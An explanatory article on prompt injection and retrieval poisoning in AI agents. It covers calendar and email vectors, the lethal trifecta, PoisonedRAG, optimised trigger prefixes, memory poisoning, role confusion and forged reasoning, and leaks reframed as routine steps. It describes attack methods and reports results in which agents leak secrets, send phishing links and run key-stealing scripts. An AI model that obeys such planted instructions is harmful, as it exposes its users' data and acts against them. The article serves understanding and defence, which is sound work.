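# Prompt injection and retrieval poisoning in AI agents: data exposure, outside actions and how to classify them

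## How AI agents read outside content and act on it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT that takes in text and generates more. The attacker gets instructions into the text the model receives, and the model follows them even though they come from someone with no authority to direct it. When models only chatted, the usual result was an odd or embarrassing reply. The danger is greater with an AI agent, a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or a calendar, to carry out a task. An agent reads messages, documents and web pages that strangers wrote, and can often open private files, send mail and delete things. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), an agent differs from a bare model, which takes one input and gives one output, because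 it keeps a memory, plans over many steps and changes its surroundings through tools.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant, "What is on my calendar today?" The model has no direct access to the calendar. It works only from its context window, which is all the text it receives at one time, and the software around the model has to supply that text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same loop works for a calendar.

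The software first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's question. It converts this text into tokens, which are integers standing for words or pieces of words, and the model generates new tokens from them. The output is either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request that the software carries out. If the user asks about today's events, for example, the model can request a list of them from the calendar. The software queries the calendar, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The context window now contains the titles, times and descriptions of the day's events, and the model can either write its answer or call another tool, perhaps to open an agenda that one of the events links to. The loop repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

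A single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin, so a short request may set off a long run of reading and acting that the user never watches. The software also includes earlier messages and tool calls in the prompt each time the user writes again. If the agent reads text from a calendar at nine o'clock, that text is still in the context window when the user asks for something unrelated five minutes later, unless the software has condensed the conversation to save space.

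### Who can write to the context window

In Codex, each item in the initial prompt carries a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority. The role indicates how much weight the model should give the item. For the calendar request, authorship looks roughly like this:

| Part of the context | What it holds here | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System and developer instructions | General rules, permissions, when to ask the user first | The model's provider and the assistant's maker |
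| Tool definitions | Descriptions of tools for listing, creating and deleting events | The assistant's maker, and whoever runs any outside tool server the user has connected |
| User message | The question about today | The user, or the author of any text the user pastes in |
| Earlier replies and tool calls | The request to list events | The model, working from everything else in the window |
| Tool output | Event titles, places and descriptions | Anyone who can get an event onto the calendar |

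The bottom row is the weak one because the software answers the user's question by pasting in text from an unknown number of other people. Priority labels help only partly because, as Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything ends up in one sequence of tokens and models cannot reliably weigh instructions by who wrote them. The bare loop also doesn't check what prompted a tool call, so if the model emits a well-formed request to delete an event, the software deletes it.

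Outsiders can put text on someone's calendar by sending an invitation, depending on the user's settings. Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* lists three. "From everyone" automatically adds any invitation sent directly to the user's address. A stricter setting does this only for known senders, meaning people who are in the user's contacts, belong to the same organisation or have dealt with the user before. The strictest adds an event only after the user responds to the invitation by email. *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* (Grossi, 2026) reports that Brown University changed its default from "From everyone" to known senders because scammers were inserting fake events directly into calendars, often bypassing the university's mail filters. The scammers wanted people to click on links, but an attacker could use the same method to get an agent to read an event description.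 According to thenote.app's *New admin controls for adding*, from August 2026 administrators of workplace accounts could limit which settings their staff may choose, with "From everyone" still the default.

The stricter settings also leave a gap, because an invitation from an unknown sender still arrives as an email. An agent that reads the inbox as well as the calendar may therefore encounter the same text there. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, and anyone with permission can add a file to a shared folder. *Invitation Is All You Need* (2025), a study of Google's Gemini assistant, reports that an invitation or an email is enough for an attack, contrary to the belief that attacks on such products require special hardware or inside knowledge.

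### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3 was asked to translate text that contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain such a trick. A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. However, *The Economist*, as quoted in Willison (2026), *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, says that Willison and others coined the term independently.

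Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an old attack on databases. A vulnerable program inserts the user's input directly into a database command, and an attacker types input that contains another command. Programs can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. In 2022 Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

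In those early cases, the attacker typed the instructions to the model, which is direct prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in content that an agent reads for its user, and the user becomes the victim. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described this form and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. When Bing Chat's browser sidebar was on, the model received instructions from the open web page even if they were hidden from the human reader.

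Greshake and colleagues' paper already describes much of what later happened to agents. Attackers can wait for a search engine to fetch a poisoned page, send the text by email, or get a user to copy and paste it. The paper also sketches an attack, with no human involved, on a personal assistant that reads mail, has access to personal data and can send mail. In early 2023 this attack was a forecast and had not been demonstrated on a real assistant. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) observes that the economics also favour the attacker, because one poisoned document can affect every user whose application retrieves it.

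Retrieval can happen without a tool call. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document store, usually for passages close in meaning to the question, and places the best matches in the context window before the model answers. RAG poisoning means planting text in the store so that the search retrieves it. If the planted text contains instructions, the attack is also indirect prompt injection. But the text may contain only a false fact, such as a wrong bank account number for a supplier, and the model can then cause harm while doing exactly what its user asked.

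People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. A jailbreak is input that gets a model to do what it was trained or told to refuse, such as explaining how to make a weapon. Willison (2024) distinguishes the two by how the prompt is put together, and maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces his definitions. Under his definitions, prompt injection requires combining untrusted text with a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the model's own safety filters and doesn't require that combination.

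Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate steps of one attack, in which injection puts the attacker's text into the context window and jailbreaking then gets past the model's refusal. Jailbreaking is often unnecessary. Deleting a calendar event is a normal task for a calendar assistant, and safety training doesn't teach models to refuse it. The deletion is a problem because an attacker requested it, and a model that resists every known jailbreak could still carry it out.

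This usage is not universal. Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks* notes that two standard references, the OWASP list of top risks for language-model applications and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, both classify jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The grouping has some logic, since both attacks work through crafted input, but it means that readers learn little from the label "prompt injection" on a security report. Willison thinks the confusion does practical harm, because developers who take injection to mean coaxing rude or dangerous text out of a chatbot conclude that it embarrasses the model vendor but is not their problem.

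### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

When an agent obeys an instruction, the possible effects depend on what the agent can access. Data exposure means information becomes available to someone not entitled to it. Exfiltration is the narrower case in which private data reaches a place an attacker can read. An external side effect is a change the agent makes outside the conversation, such as deleting an event or sending a message.

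Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together leave an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate outward. His post links to seventeen reports of such attacks on commercial products from April 2023 to June 2025, including EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking the route for sending data out, without making the model less susceptible to injected instructions.

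Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot that can be used to try the test. It reads incoming mail from anyone, can search the user's whole inbox, and can send messages. An attacker sends it a spam email containing instructions to collect private messages and forward them. The attack succeeds because Email-Bot has all three properties. Removing any one would stop the theft: if the agent reads mail only from trusted senders, the instructions never reach it; if the inbox is empty, there is nothing to steal; and if a person must approve each draft, the stolen text should not be sent, assuming the person reads the draft.

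A calendar assistant could be designed so that it cannot communicate outward. It could read the user's events, including those sent by strangers, and create, move and delete them, but it could not send email, invite guests, open web pages, or display images and links from outside. All these routes must be closed because, as Willison points out, any web request can carry data to an attacker, even one that only loads a picture. The assistant would then lack the third property and pass the trifecta test.

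A calendar agent that can't send data out can still follow an instruction in a stranger's event description to delete tomorrow's meetings. The attacker learns nothing, but the user could miss a job interview. The "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally) describes the conditions for data theft, so an agent that is safe by that test may still do a lot of other damage.

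Meta's rule partly addresses this. Without human supervision, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session, and the rule widens the third to "change state or communicate externally". The calendar assistant then has all three, so a person would have to approve the deletion. But the rule allows an unsupervised agent to read untrusted content and change things if it has no access to sensitive systems or private data. Willison (2025) objects in *New prompt injection papers* that this pair alone can do harm. An agent that manages a public room-booking page holds no secrets, but a planted instruction could still make it delete the bookings. Meta could reply that the booking page is a sensitive system. That would answer the objection, but it stretches "sensitive" to cover anything worth protecting, which makes the rule much less simple than it looks.

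Planted instructions can corrupt an assistant's answers even if it cannot send or change anything. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outbound network requests to keep stolen data from getting out. But OpenAI acknowledges in its help text, as quoted by Willison, that planted instructions in a cached web page or an uploaded file "could still affect the behavior or accuracy of a response". Meta counts this kind of misinformation among the lower-consequence outcomes, which seems right on average but wrong in particular cases. A read-only calendar assistant that wrongly tells its user the day is free can cause the same missed interview as one that deletes the event, although the calendar stays intact and the error is easier to trace.

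### From planted text to harm

In this kind of attack, someone plants text, the agent retrieves it, and the model follows the instructions in it. The agent then leaks private data or takes an action that its user never asked for. Brodt and colleagues divide attacks into seven stages, an approach borrowed from malware analysis, and include steps such as persisting in the agent's memory and spreading to other users. They apply this model to 36 studies and incidents. They report at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more stages in their abstract, but at least 15 in their introduction, so the exact number is uncertain.

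The shorter chain can break at any step. If the user asks about today's events, the search won't return a hostile invitation for next month. If a search does return the invitation, the model may treat it as an ordinary appointment and read out the title. If the model obeys the invitation's instructions, the tool it needs may be missing or may require the user's approval. The steps can also be weeks apart. Chu describes an agent that picks up a document in a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory, and the effect appears weeks later in an unrelated session. By then, the user would not connect the effect to the search, and that day's logs would not show the connection.

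## How planted text gets into retrieval results

A model reads planted text only if the retrieval software selects it from the document store. The store may hold millions of passages, and the model might read five of them for any one question. The software picks the passages closest in meaning to the question, regardless of who wrote them or whether they are true, and an attacker can write text to meet that criterion.

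### Chunks, vectors and the top k

The software prepares the store in advance. It splits each document into chunks, often about a paragraph long, because the embedding model works only on fairly short texts. This model then turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in a common small model, 4,096 in a large one). Developers train embedding models so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions.

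When a user asks a question, the software turns the question into a vector too, scores every chunk against it and copies the k best chunks into the context window. The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the chunk's. The top line multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the bottom line multiplies the vectors' lengths. The result lies between −1 and 1, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

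An example with two numbers per vector shows how an attack on the ranking works. The question has the vector (1, 0), and k = 2. The store has two genuine chunks on the subject, and an attacker adds a third. All the vectors have a length of about 1, so each chunk's cosine with the question is approximately its first number.

| Chunk | Vector | Cosine with the question | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | (0.95, 0.312) | 0.95 | 1 |
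| Genuine A | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 2 |
| Genuine B | (0.70, 0.714) | 0.70 | 3 |

Before the attack, retrieval would have returned A and B. Now it returns the planted chunk and A, so if B was the passage that contradicted the planted text, the contradiction never reaches the model. The planted chunk scored 0.95, but any score above 0.70 would have pushed B out. In general, planted text has to score higher than the k-th best genuine chunk, so questions that the store covers badly are easier to attack.

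### PoisonedRAG and its two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The search must return the text for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition), and the model must give the attacker's answer after reading it (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question will score very high in the search but won't contain the attacker's answer.

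The researchers joined two parts to make each planted text. One part is a passage of about 30 words that presents the false answer as fact, for example that Tim Cook has become the head of OpenAI. GPT-4 wrote these passages, and the researchers had it try again if a model that read only the passage didn't give the false answer. This took between one and three attempts on average. The other part helps the search find the text. An attacker who can't inspect the embedding model uses the question itself, because no other text is more similar to it. An attacker who has the model's parameters, as anyone does when the model is public, can adjust the wording to further increase the text's measured similarity to the question.

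The tests used three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages, taken from Wikipedia and the web. For each collection, the researchers chose 100 questions with short factual answers, made up a wrong answer to each and planted five texts per question. The search returned the five passages with the highest dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model and the question itself as the search part of each planted text, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections. Seven other models gave it between 88% and 98% of the time. Access to the embedding model's parameters made little difference.

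Zou and colleagues also tried simpler attacks, which show why both conditions matter. The figures below are for Natural Questions, the smallest of the three collections.

| Planted text | Share of the five retrieved passages that came from the attacker | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| A string optimised to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| An instruction to give the answer, with the question inside it | 73% | 62% |
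| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
| The question plus the false passage | 96% | 97% |

The 97% comes from a test that favoured the attacker. The attacker planted five texts per question and the search returned five passages, so nearly everything the model read came from the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows the attacker only one text per question and still reports better results than earlier attacks. But Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, repeated PoisonedRAG's attack with a single text, on the same collection and with the model Llama 2 7B. The search still returned the text for 99% of questions, but the attack succeeded on only 58%, compared with 97% for that model in the original test. The four genuine passages returned with the false one evidently make the attack less likely to succeed.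 The models in both tests are long out of date, so the two conditions are now a better guide than the percentages.

### The retrieval barrier

Chang and colleagues' main criticism is that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection did not test whether the planted instructions would be retrieved. Some testers put the instruction in the latest email and had the user ask about the latest email. Others used a store with a single malicious text in it, or required the user's question to contain special trigger words. Tests like these measure only what a model does with the planted text after it has been retrieved.

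Chang and colleagues tested this on 11 public collections that researchers use to compare search systems. They added an instruction to each one to answer every question with the same word. The smallest collection held 26,000 scientific documents and the largest 8.8 million web passages, and the others covered subjects including medicine, finance and fact-checking. The instruction never reached the top five results in 100 queries on each collection.

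They then added what they call a trigger fragment, a short run of tokens at the front that serves only to raise the similarity score. In their scenario, the attacker can't see the store or the embedding model's internals, but can send text to the same model through its public interface and get vectors back. A program draws 5,000 random ten-token prefixes, attaches each to the instruction and measures the cosine between the result and the target query. It keeps the best fifth, shifts the odds at each position a little over halfway towards the tokens in those prefixes, and draws again. This is called the cross-entropy method. Thirty rounds take up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model and cost about $0.21 per target query with one of OpenAI's models. The prefix that the researchers print as an example is a jumble of topic words and stray punctuation.

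The instruction reached the top five for 29.5% of queries on average with three tokens in front of it, and for 95.6% with ten. With ten tokens, it reached the top five for every query in seven of the 11 collections. Success depended on the score of the fifth-best genuine document, the equivalent of chunk B's 0.70 in the worked example. The size of the collection made no visible difference. In a medical collection where the attack never failed, the fifth-best score averaged about 0.64. In the web collection, it averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack worked and as much as 0.82 where it failed.

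The attacker needs to know in advance roughly what the user will ask, because the program builds each prefix for a particular query. The exact wording matters less. When the researchers paraphrased the queries, retrieval fell by less than 10% in most collections. The attacker also needs to know or guess the embedding model. A prefix built on the smallest Qwen3 embedding model worked only 10% of the time against OpenAI's, although prefixes built on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. In the abstract, the researchers claim near-100% retrieval "across 11 benchmarks and 8 embedding models", but they compared the eight models on a single collection of finance questions.

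All these searches ranked results by embeddings alone. Many deployed systems also match keywords or use a second model to reorder the top results. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested neither method and that either could weaken the attack.

### From the search result to the agent's action

When the search returned the instruction, most of the 11 open models tested in a plain RAG system gave the fixed word on nearly every query. Without the prefix, the attack never worked because the instruction never reached the models.

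The test on agents used the Enron emails, a public archive of real company mail. The researchers picked one user's mailbox, had a model write ten questions that user might ask, and planted one malicious email per question. The agent could search the mail, send messages, look up contacts and run Python code. In another version, one agent assigned tasks to others that searched, wrote code or ran it. The table gives success rates for the most effective form of the email, which had the trigger first, then the question, then the instruction.

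| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Give a fixed answer | 16% | 4% |
| Copy the instruction into outgoing mail | 18% | 64% |
| Send a phishing link to every contact | 98% | 84% |
| Run a script, one agent | 2% | 22% |
| Run a script, several agents | 80% | 36% |

The search put the planted email in the top five results in almost every run, so the differences in the table come from what happened after retrieval. The 80% in the bottom row, the study's headline result, is for a script that sends out the user's SSH keys (the files that let someone log in to other machines). The printed version of the script only reads a test file and sends it to an address on the same computer. The rate is based on ten questions, each run five times, with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. With a single agent, GPT-4o almost never ran the script. Chang and colleagues suggest that the group version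 differs because the agent that runs the code receives it from a teammate and sees neither the email nor the user's question.

Agents often rewrite a question into their own search terms before searching, which makes the query harder for an attacker to guess. In the test where the email had to copy itself, an email that began with the user's question reached GPT-4o's top five results only 56% of the time. The same method worked every time in the other agent tests, so the optimised prefix isn't always necessary.

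The objection that earlier tests assumed the planted text would be retrieved is a good one for large stores that rank by meaning, but much weaker for a calendar. A request for today's events returns everything dated today, regardless of its similarity to the query, and the sender of an invitation chooses the date. Similarly, a test in which the user asks for the latest email is an unrealistic model of searching a ten-year archive, but quite close to how people use an assistant in the morning.

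### False facts and planted instructions

"Poisoning" covers both false facts and planted instructions, which behave differently in the search and in the model. The model uses a false fact as evidence for its answer. If it follows a planted instruction, the result may be unrelated to the user's question, and an agent can send mail or run code.

Planted false facts are retrieved more easily than off-topic instructions, because a false statement about a subject is still about that subject. When Chang and colleagues planted single false passages with no trigger, the search returned them for 56% of questions in Natural Questions, 46% in the web collection and 100% in HotpotQA, a collection of questions that require combining several facts. Their bare instruction, which wasn't about any particular subject, was retrieved for 0% of questions in all three. The two tests used different embedding models,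 but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. The finding that ordinary injected text never gets retrieved therefore applies to off-topic instructions, but not to false statements about the subject being searched.

In PoisonedRAG's comparison, false passages that began with the question also changed answers more often than injected instructions did (97% versus 62% on Natural Questions). The paper gives another reason to prefer false passages: detectors can identify injected instructions quite reliably, but a false passage looks like any other.

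A false fact affects only questions on its own subject, so the attacker has to prepare one for each subject. With a planted instruction, the attacker can try to make the agent do anything its tools allow, whatever the user was asking about. But a false fact can also lead to an outside action if the agent acts on what it reads. If an agent pays invoices and looks up the supplier's account number in a poisoned store, a false number sends the payment to the wrong account without any instruction from the attacker.

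### Who can write to the store

A public web index, a company wiki and a mailbox differ mainly in how an outsider adds text to them and how many people later retrieve it.

| Store | Who can add text | Main obstacle for an outsider | Who may retrieve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web index | Anyone who can publish a page or edit a public one | Competition from other pages | Anyone who asks about the subject |
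| Company wiki | Staff, and outsiders whose text someone copies in | Getting an account or a way in | Everyone in the company with access |
| Mailbox | Anyone who knows the address | Spam filters, and the user's other mail | Usually one person's agent |

The web is the most open of these and has the largest audience. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents, far more than the handful of texts per question that an attack needs. A live search engine may be harder to fool than the tests suggest, because the researchers searched fixed copies of web passages by embedding, while search engines also rank pages by other signals.

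Outsiders can get text into a private company store, because a lot of the text in internal systems starts outside. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider, which understates the risk. Brodt and colleagues collected cases in which attackers got text into a Salesforce agent through a web form for sales enquiries, and into a coding assistant through a ticket in Jira, a program for tracking tasks and bug reports. In another case, a message in a public Slack channel led to the theft of data from private channels. A wiki is safer than these systems only as long as nobody pastes customer messages into it or connects it to systems that accept them. Once the text is in, it can reach every employee who asks a related question, and they have more reason to trust it than a web page.

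A mailbox is the easiest store for an attacker to write to, but each message reaches the fewest victims. A small mailbox may hold little else on a given subject, so a planted email might only have to outrank weak matches to be retrieved.

### Why memory makes an injection last

Planted text can keep working long after the agent first reads it. In the shortest case, it lasts until the task ends, because the software gives the model the whole context window again at every step. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on AgentDojo, a standard set of test tasks for agents. In four-step tasks, attacks succeeded 61% of the time when the planted text arrived at the first step, 15% at the second, 6% at the third and never at the last. The early and late attacks may have involved different tasks, so repeated reading might not explain the whole difference.

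Planted text lasts beyond the task only if it is stored somewhere the agent will look again. Brodt and colleagues distinguish text in stored documents, which returns only when a search selects it, from text in an assistant's saved memory, which returns in every conversation. Searches can keep retrieving a hostile email or wiki page until somebody deletes it. Saved memory, such as ChatGPT's "memories", is a stronger form of persistence because the attacker doesn't have to guess which questions will retrieve the text.

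*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email claiming that the user likes to have outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a user preference and forward every later invoice too, long after the email has left the context window.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which text gets from a web page or an email into memory:

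- The text tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does.
- The agent has a standing rule to save anything useful, and the text looks useful.
- The context window fills up or the session ends, and the model writes a summary to keep. An attacker can repeat a claim so that it seems important enough to include.
- The agent finishes a task and saves the steps as a procedure for next time, with the attacker's step among them.

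In each case, the memory entry usually doesn't record where the claim came from, and current systems have no robust way to track this. The agent first read the claim in text from an unknown third party, but later treats it as established information.

However, storing the text doesn't guarantee that the agent will retrieve it later. Memory systems often summarise or rewrite what they save, and *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a saved entry can still rank too low for the agent to recall it. The text must therefore meet the retrieval condition again within the agent's memory.

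Dash and colleagues measured how often two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, saved an attacker's content to memory and acted on it in a later session. OpenClaw saved the content in 34% of attempts and later acted on 17% of the saved entries. HERMES saved it in 67% of attempts and acted on 65% of the entries. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. The agents' designs explain much of the gap. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls the search tool. The difference was especially wide for false facts presented as ordinary policy, which OpenClaw saved in 8% of attempts and HERMES in 65%. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web tests, the researchers supplied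 the hostile text in a labelled block instead of having the agent fetch it.

Yang and colleagues tracked planted text across sessions. They added one malicious passage to one tool result in the first session, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each with a fresh context window, so the passage could return only through memory. They compared five memory systems, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the model. In the basic test, four of the systems stored some trace of the passage in at least 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts separate facts from each session, did so in 61%.

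The systems differed more in what they retrieved. A-MEM, which stores linked notes, returned some of the passage in 90% of later tasks. Graphiti did so in only 33% because, although it stores the full record of a session, its search returns short statements of how things are related, which often left out the instruction. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 8% to 21% of later tasks, depending on the system. When the researchers had another model refine the passage for each memory system, the highest rate rose to 46%.

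Poisoned entries also multiplied. When an agent recalls the false preference and acts on it, it may save a record of what it did, and that record repeats the preference. Anyone cleaning up would therefore have to find these records as well as the original entry.

An agent with a long history is harder to poison. Yang and colleagues filled each memory with about 50 harmless conversations before the attack, so the malicious passage had to compete with them for a place in the results. In all five systems, the passage was retrieved and followed less often than in the same tasks without that history. With Letta, the agent never carried out the attacker's goal. With Memora, it did so in only 5% of later tasks, but at least once in 45% of the runs.

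## Why models obey planted instructions, and how often

Once planted text is in the context window, the attack works only if the model treats it as an instruction. Models sometimes do, even though the software labels the text as a tool's output and training has taught them to give such text little authority. Published success rates range from below 1% to nearly 100%. Models do differ that much, but differences between the tests also affect the rates.

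### Labels in a single stream of text

The model receives the roles in an agent's prompt as tags, text markers that show where each role's part begins and ends. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these tags to a formatting trick. Early language models only continued text, so a person who typed an arithmetic problem might get another problem back instead of an answer. People learned to write the prompt as a dialogue, with a speaker's name before each line, so that the model would continue it with an answer. Developers later replaced the names with formal tags, which the software inserts and the user doesn't control.

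Developers now rely on the tags for security as well. They train models to respect the roles' order of priority and to use tool output as information without obeying it, but nothing enforces this order when the model runs. An operating system can stop a program from opening a file however the request is worded. A tag can't block a planted instruction in this way, because the model computes each new token from all the tokens before it, including the tag and the instruction. The tag makes the model less likely to obey, but well-chosen wording can make obedience likely again.

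Some developers add their own delimiters, for example by putting a retrieved web page between special markers with a note that everything inside is data. This can make an attack harder, but the markers are also just tokens, and the model treats the text inside them as data only to the extent that it was trained to.

### Where the comparison with SQL injection holds and fails

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns developers against relying on the analogy with SQL injection that gave prompt injection its name. In a post on the centre's blog, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025) grants that the two attacks look alike. His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model does. As in SQL injection, text that the developer meant as data works as a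 command, and an outsider gets to use the program's privileges.

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection by keeping commands and data apart, but prompt injection has no equivalent fix. The queries work because a database engine treats commands and data as different kinds of thing. A language model does not distinguish between them because, in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train the model to favour real instructions, mark the data or scan for attacks, but each measure tries to add a distinction that the technology lacks. David C is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

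He prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can't fully repair a language model and should instead limit the damage it can do when fooled. Chu surveyed 116 papers and reached a similar diagnosis, tracing every attack on agents' tools in them to misplaced trust, although a single author classified the papers.

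David C keeps one part of the comparison with SQL injection as a warning. SQL injection peaked around 2010, when websites had come to depend on databases but most had not yet protected them. It took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults arrived. He expects the same pattern if companies put language models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

His argument shows that developers have no guarantee, but it leaves open how often attacks succeed. A learned boundary could in principle become very reliable without ever becoming certain.

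### Text that sounds like the user

Ye and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the failure occurs because a model infers who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds and gives the tag little weight. They call this role confusion. On this account, a model gives a command on a web page the user's authority if the command reads like something a user would write.

The researchers point out that a model can resist a planted command in two ways. It can identify the command as coming from a tool, which should protect it however the command is worded. Or it can recognise a type of attack it met in training, which protects it only against similar attacks. Both lead to the same behaviour, so they looked at the model's internal state to tell them apart.

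Their role probe is a simple classifier that takes the numbers inside the model at a token and estimates which role the model has assigned to that token. They trained it on ordinary web text, using five copies of each passage, one each in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags. The words were identical in all five copies, so the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

The researchers first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening, where the tags made almost no difference. The passages of model reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% with the whole conversation in user tags. The researchers then took 200 real conversations and put tool tags around text written by users, which is roughly what a model receives when a web page contains a command. In four open models, this text still scored between 76% and 88%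 as user text, and at most 20% as tool output.

The researchers next tested whether this measure predicted behaviour. They had an agent summarise a web page that contained a command to upload a private file. They kept the command the same but placed it in 212 different settings, some of which claimed that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest as user text, and 70% in the group where it scored highest. The score also predicted success among just the settings that claimed the user had written the command, so it reflects more than the presence of that claim.

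That result is only a correlation, since a setting that makes a command sound like the user might also make it more persuasive for other reasons. Ye and colleagues provide better causal evidence from another attack, in which the planted text imitates the model's own private reasoning. In an agent test, ordinary planted commands succeeded 0% to 2% of the time on every model but one, where they reached 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rates to between 56% and 70%. In chat tests, success fell from 61% to 10% when another model rewrote the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument. Absurd arguments worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% versus 63%), so the models were apparently not evaluating the argument at all.

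If the theory is right and models mistake user-like text in a tool result for the user's own words, ordinary commands should have worked more often than they did. Ye and colleagues suggest that the models recognised a familiar attack, and conclude that current resistance comes from memorised patterns. This is plausible for the models they tested, but they probed only four, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and assumed that each role corresponds to a direction in the model's internal numbers. Larger models may separate the roles better, but nobody can tell whether they do from a low success rate alone.

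### The same leak as a routine step

If models resist by recognising familiar attacks, rewording an attack should often get past them. Rahman and Kim (2026) tested this in *The Framing Gap* by changing how a planted page described a leak but not the leak itself.

The researchers asked an agent to summarise a web page. Its context window also held a canary, a fake secret that is easy to spot if it turns up elsewhere, and a rule that the secret could go to only one trusted server. The tools recorded the agent's requests without sending anything. The researchers ran each trial with a clean page and with one containing planted instructions. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent leaked the secret with the planted instructions but not with the clean page.

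In the first 200 trials, GPT-4o resisted all ten types of attack tested, including direct commands, hidden text and encoded text. The next trials used eight versions of one of those types, seven of which presented leaking a secret as ordinary procedure. Some made the secret look like a required part of a technical request, and others made the attacker's server look like the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of these trials, with rates for individual versions ranging from 0% to 100%.

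| Model | Ten original attack types | Mostly reframed versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10% | 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 26% | 27.5% |

Mistral 7B is the exception, and Rahman and Kim don't claim to know why.

GPT-4o seems to have followed the planted step because it looked like part of the job, without connecting it to the secret it was supposed to protect. The reframed pages could instead have persuaded the model to disregard its duty to keep the secret, so the researchers tested it with the confidentiality rule removed. It still leaked nothing under the original attacks, and its leak rate under the reframed ones rose from 31.9% to 38.1%. That rise is smaller than the gap between two runs of the same setup, which gave 31.9% and 40%, so the rule had very little effect.

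The wording of the page mattered much more than the rule. When a page described the secret as a credential, such as a password or key, GPT-4o never leaked it, even if the same template worked well with another description. This fits the idea that certain words trigger the model's resistance.

Rewording a working attack was easier than inventing a new one. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of one strong version, and these succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. They estimate that an attacker who tried three of them would succeed at least once about 96% of the time, although that estimate is based on only five paraphrases. Thirteen newly written pages, each with a different pretext, failed in all 130 trials.

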